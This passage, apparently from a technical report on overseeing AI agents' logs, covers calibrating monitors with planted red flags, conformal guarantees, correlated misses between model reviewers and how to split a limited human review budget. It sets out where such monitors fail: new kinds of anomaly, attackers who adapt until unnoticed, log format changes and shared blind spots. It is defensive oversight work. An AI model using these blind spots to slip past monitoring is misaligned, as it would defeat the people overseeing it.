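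The overseer can instead calibrate the whole chain, counting a planted case as a miss wherever it got lost. But conformal risk control assumes that a more cautious threshold never causes additional misses, which may not hold in a pipeline with a summary. If the search passes on twice as many records, the summary has half as much space for each and may drop a red flag that it would otherwise have included. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their method can fail badly in such cases. *Learn then Test* does not need this assumption, so it is the safer choice for a whole pipeline.

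Adding a filter after calibration can also invalidate the guarantee. Bedi and colleagues wanted to show clinicians important sentences that were missing from a summary, while leaving out no more than 15% of the true omissions on average. When they calibrated only the importance score and then added a filter to remove sentences that the summary seemed to cover, they left out 19% to 50% of the true omissions. They met the target when they calibrated the score and the filter together.

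### Summaries with a guarantee

*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the summary itself. The method selects sentences from the document instead of writing new ones. A model scores the importance of every sentence, and the researchers set a threshold using 100 documents whose important sentences are known. The summary consists of every sentence that reaches the threshold. The user chooses how many of the important sentences a summary must contain and how often it may fall short.

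A guarantee can add a lot of text to a summary when the sentence scores are imperfect. The researchers aimed to keep at least 80% of the important sentences in at least 80% of documents. With scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash, they could remove 49% of the sentences from customer service conversations, 37% from company earnings calls and 26% from news articles. Only about 10% of the sentences in the earnings calls were important, so a perfect scorer could have removed around 90%. Newer models would probably do better.

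Instructing GPT-4o mini to keep a given share of the important information in the earnings calls worked for only 55% to 70% of its summaries. When the model rewrote the selected sentences instead, its summaries were just as short but kept more of the important information. The rewriting has no guarantee, however, because the model can drop something while making the text more readable.

A summary could meet the 80% target and still omit the only red flag. An overseer should require the summary to keep every important sentence, or count only red flags as important during calibration.

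Bedi and colleagues leave the summary unchanged and list the sentences it probably should have covered. They aim, with 95% confidence, for the list to leave out no more than 15% of a document's omissions on average, which requires at least 19 calibration documents. Across five collections, the list left out an average of 2% to 10%, well within the target. But it left out at least one omission for 56% to 94% of the long documents. A guarantee about the average share is therefore quite weak if a single omission could be disastrous.

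Three clinicians, all members of the research team, also tested the lists in 75 reviews. Without the list, they found 50% of the omissions. With it, 79% were either on the list or found by the clinician, and the reviews took no longer. The clinicians' own detection rate rose from 50% to 60%, which was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that they had stopped looking for omissions themselves.

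#### Recall targets in document review

Lawyers and medical researchers also set recall targets for document searches, usually with methods that estimate how many relevant documents remain. With a 95% target, one version of the stopping rule in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* reached an average recall of 95.9%. It saved 56% of the reading, after an allowance for the documents it missed.

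A stopping rule can achieve high average recall and still often miss its target. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) reports results for a target of 90% recall. On one set of medical reviews, average recall was 92% after people had read 9% of the documents, but the rule reached the target in only 80% of the reviews. On a legal collection, people read 3% of the documents, average recall was 83%, and the rule reached the target half the time.

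### When the next red flag is different

The previous sections showed that people must read most of the discarded pile to rule out a few misses by sampling. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no audit can avoid this. To rule out *m* misses among *N* discarded records, people must read a number of records roughly proportional to *N* / *m*, even if they also check everything the pipeline selected. Conformal risk control needs only 99 cases because it assumes that the known red flags and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that nobody could tell from the cases themselves which came first.

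The most obvious calibration cases, red flags that the pipeline found in the past, violate this assumption. They include none of the red flags it missed, so the miss rate will look too low. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that checking only the selected records can never put a useful limit on what a search missed. The overseer needs planted cases or incidents discovered without the pipeline.

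A new kind of anomaly breaks the assumption too. Suppose one future red flag in ten belongs to a kind that was not in the calibration set and that the model always scores as harmless. If it misses 5% of the others, the overall miss rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

which is almost three times the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct for a known change in the mix of cases by giving some of them more weight. But no weight can help with a kind of event that has no examples. Attackers make this worse, since they can keep changing their methods until nobody seems to notice.

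A change of model is easier to handle. Suppose a new version generally gives lower scores, so that 20 of the same 99 red flags fall below the old threshold. The miss rate would immediately rise to about 20%. The overseer can prevent this by rescoring the calibration cases with the new model and setting a new threshold before the switch.

Rescoring the old cases won't reveal a change in the log format. If an update renames the field that contains each command, the model may receive a blank and score the record as harmless. The old cases still use the old field name, so their scores don't change, and the record counts still match. New planted cases that pass through the live logging software would expose the fault. A daily count of records that reach the threshold would also expose it if the count suddenly fell, say from 2,000 to 500.

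Bedi and colleagues tested whether their thresholds still worked on different documents. They calibrated their omission lists on each of five collections and applied the thresholds to the other four. The average share of omissions left out of the lists stayed within 15% in 19 of 20 combinations and was 15.5% in the other. This is encouraging, but the thresholds were cautious on the original collections, which left room for results to worsen, and all the collections were medical or biomedical. For unsupported statements, a threshold set on short hospital records failed on long ones from the same collection. At least one unsupported statement went unflagged in 17.5% of the long records, above the target of 15%.

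The guarantee also depends on who decides what counts as a red flag, so an overseer who calibrates on a model's labels has a guarantee only about what that model labels as one. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5's labels for calibration, then checked the results against two clinicians' judgments. On a small set of consultations, the lists left out 3% of the omissions by GPT-5's labels, 7% by one clinician's judgments and 21% by the other's.

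### Two readers can miss the same things

If two readers each find 80% of the red flags and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same flag 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so together they find 96%. A rate of 80% is realistic for both people and models. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), people and GPT-5.4 each found about 82% to 83% of the articles known to be relevant, while keeping 42% to 45% of all articles for a closer look.

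The 96% is much less realistic, because some red flags are hard for everyone. Let *q* be each reader's miss rate and *φ* the correlation between their misses, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The share that both miss is

*q*² + *φ* *q* (1 − *q*)

The table applies this to two readers who each find 80% of anomalies. The correlations come from studies in which models judged answers or texts, so they are only a rough guide to the correlations between readers of logs.

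| Correlation | Where it comes from | Found by at least one reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated misses | 96% |
| 0.07 | A leading model and a small open-weight one | 95% |
| 0.21 | The average for ten judges built from small models | 93% |
| 0.39 | The average for a panel of nine models | 90% |
| 1 | Identical misses | 80% |

Hossain and colleagues measured the second and third correlations. The fourth is from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), where nine models together provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

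Correlations between pairs of models can still understate how often a large group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, about two and a half times as many as the correlations predicted. Wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern, so some of the 17 may not be model errors.

Models probably share errors partly because they learn from much of the same text and partly because some red flags would look like routine work to almost any reader. Kim and colleagues found more similar errors in models from the same company or with the same basic design. They also found that better models share more errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same.

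A simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how this can leave some cases with no chance of being noticed. Each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview at all. If the rankings had been unrelated, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of these applicants were probably a poor fit, so the models may have been right to agree on them. But the models could also agree in ranking a red flag low because it looks like routine work, and it would then go unnoticed.

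#### How to combine the readers

How an overseer combines the readers' answers matters as much as how many readers there are. A majority vote can discard correct minority answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. These results are another reason to send a record to a person if any reader flags it.

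A second reader who can overrule the first has the opposite effect. In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) simulated three attack detectors with an analyst who recognises 90% of real attacks. When the analyst checked 12% of the alarms, the system detected 97% of attacks. When she checked them all, false alarms fell sharply, but detection fell to 89% because she dismissed some real attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues assume that the detectors' misses are unrelated and that automatic responses to unchecked alarms always work, and they acknowledge that both assumptions may be wrong. The result is a good reason to have someone recheck a sample of the alarms the analyst dismisses, but not to remove her, because few organisations would let software act on every alarm.

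The overseer can use planted cases to measure how much two reviewers' finds overlap. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) proposes counting the share of one reviewer's correct finds that the other missed. Suppose each of two models catches 80 of 100 planted cases. If they catch 96 between them, the second model adds as much as an independent reader would, but if they catch only 82, the money would be better spent on a different kind of reader. Two models that read the same summary will both miss whatever it omits, so at least one should read the raw records.

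### Dividing 200 reviews a day

Suppose the company's agents now produce a million records a day, including ten red flags, and its staff can review 200 of them. At five minutes per record, the review takes about 17 hours a day, or two full-time jobs. Three of the ten red flags are types on the mandatory list, and the other seven resemble the 99 calibration cases.

A threshold that catches 95% of those seven would send people about 2,000 records a day, as in the earlier example. Reviewing them would take about 21 full-time reviewers, so the company can't afford the guarantee. Instead, the overseer raises the threshold so that about 120 records reach it each day. Of the 99 calibration cases, 39 fall below this threshold, so it catches about 60% of such red flags, and she can be 95% confident that it catches at least 52%. Like the limit of 100 sentences that Lin and colleagues used, this keeps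 the workload predictable, but recall then depends on the quality of the ranking.

She divides the 200 reviews as follows.

| Records reviewed | Reviews a day | Red flags that reach a person each day |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory items | 40 | 3 of the 3 on the list |
| Highest scores | 120 | 4.2 of the other 7 |
| Random sample of the next 1,880 scores | 30 | 0.04 |
| Random sample of everything else | 10 | Almost none |

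About seven of the ten red flags reach a person. If people recognise 80% of those, between five and six lead to a decision.

Only the mandatory items are guaranteed a review, and even that guarantee can fail. If an incident triggers 500 of them, 40 reviews will not be enough. The overseer should decide in advance who will help and how software will group repeated events, so that nobody drops the rest without saying so. On quiet days, the unused reviews can go to the records with the highest scores.

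The 30 reviews just below the higher threshold find a red flag only about once a month, but they can be used to estimate how many the pipeline misses. People read one in 63 of these records, so each red flag they find represents about 63 that the pipeline missed. One or two finds a month would suggest roughly two to four misses a day in this group. The estimate is rough at first but improves over several months, and it could help persuade the company to pay for more reviewers.

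The last ten reviews are almost useless for finding a rare event. Even if they turn up nothing for a year, there could still be hundreds of red flags a day among the remaining 998,000 records. But if a fault affects 1% of all records, ten random records a day have a 95% chance of including an example within a month, even if nobody has thought to look for it.

Sampling also means that people may see fewer red flags. If the overseer gave those 40 reviews to the records with the highest scores instead, recall for the unlisted red flags might rise from 60% to 63%, and people would see one more red flag about every five days. But she would then have only the calibration cases for estimating how many she was missing, and they can't show when real red flags start to look different.
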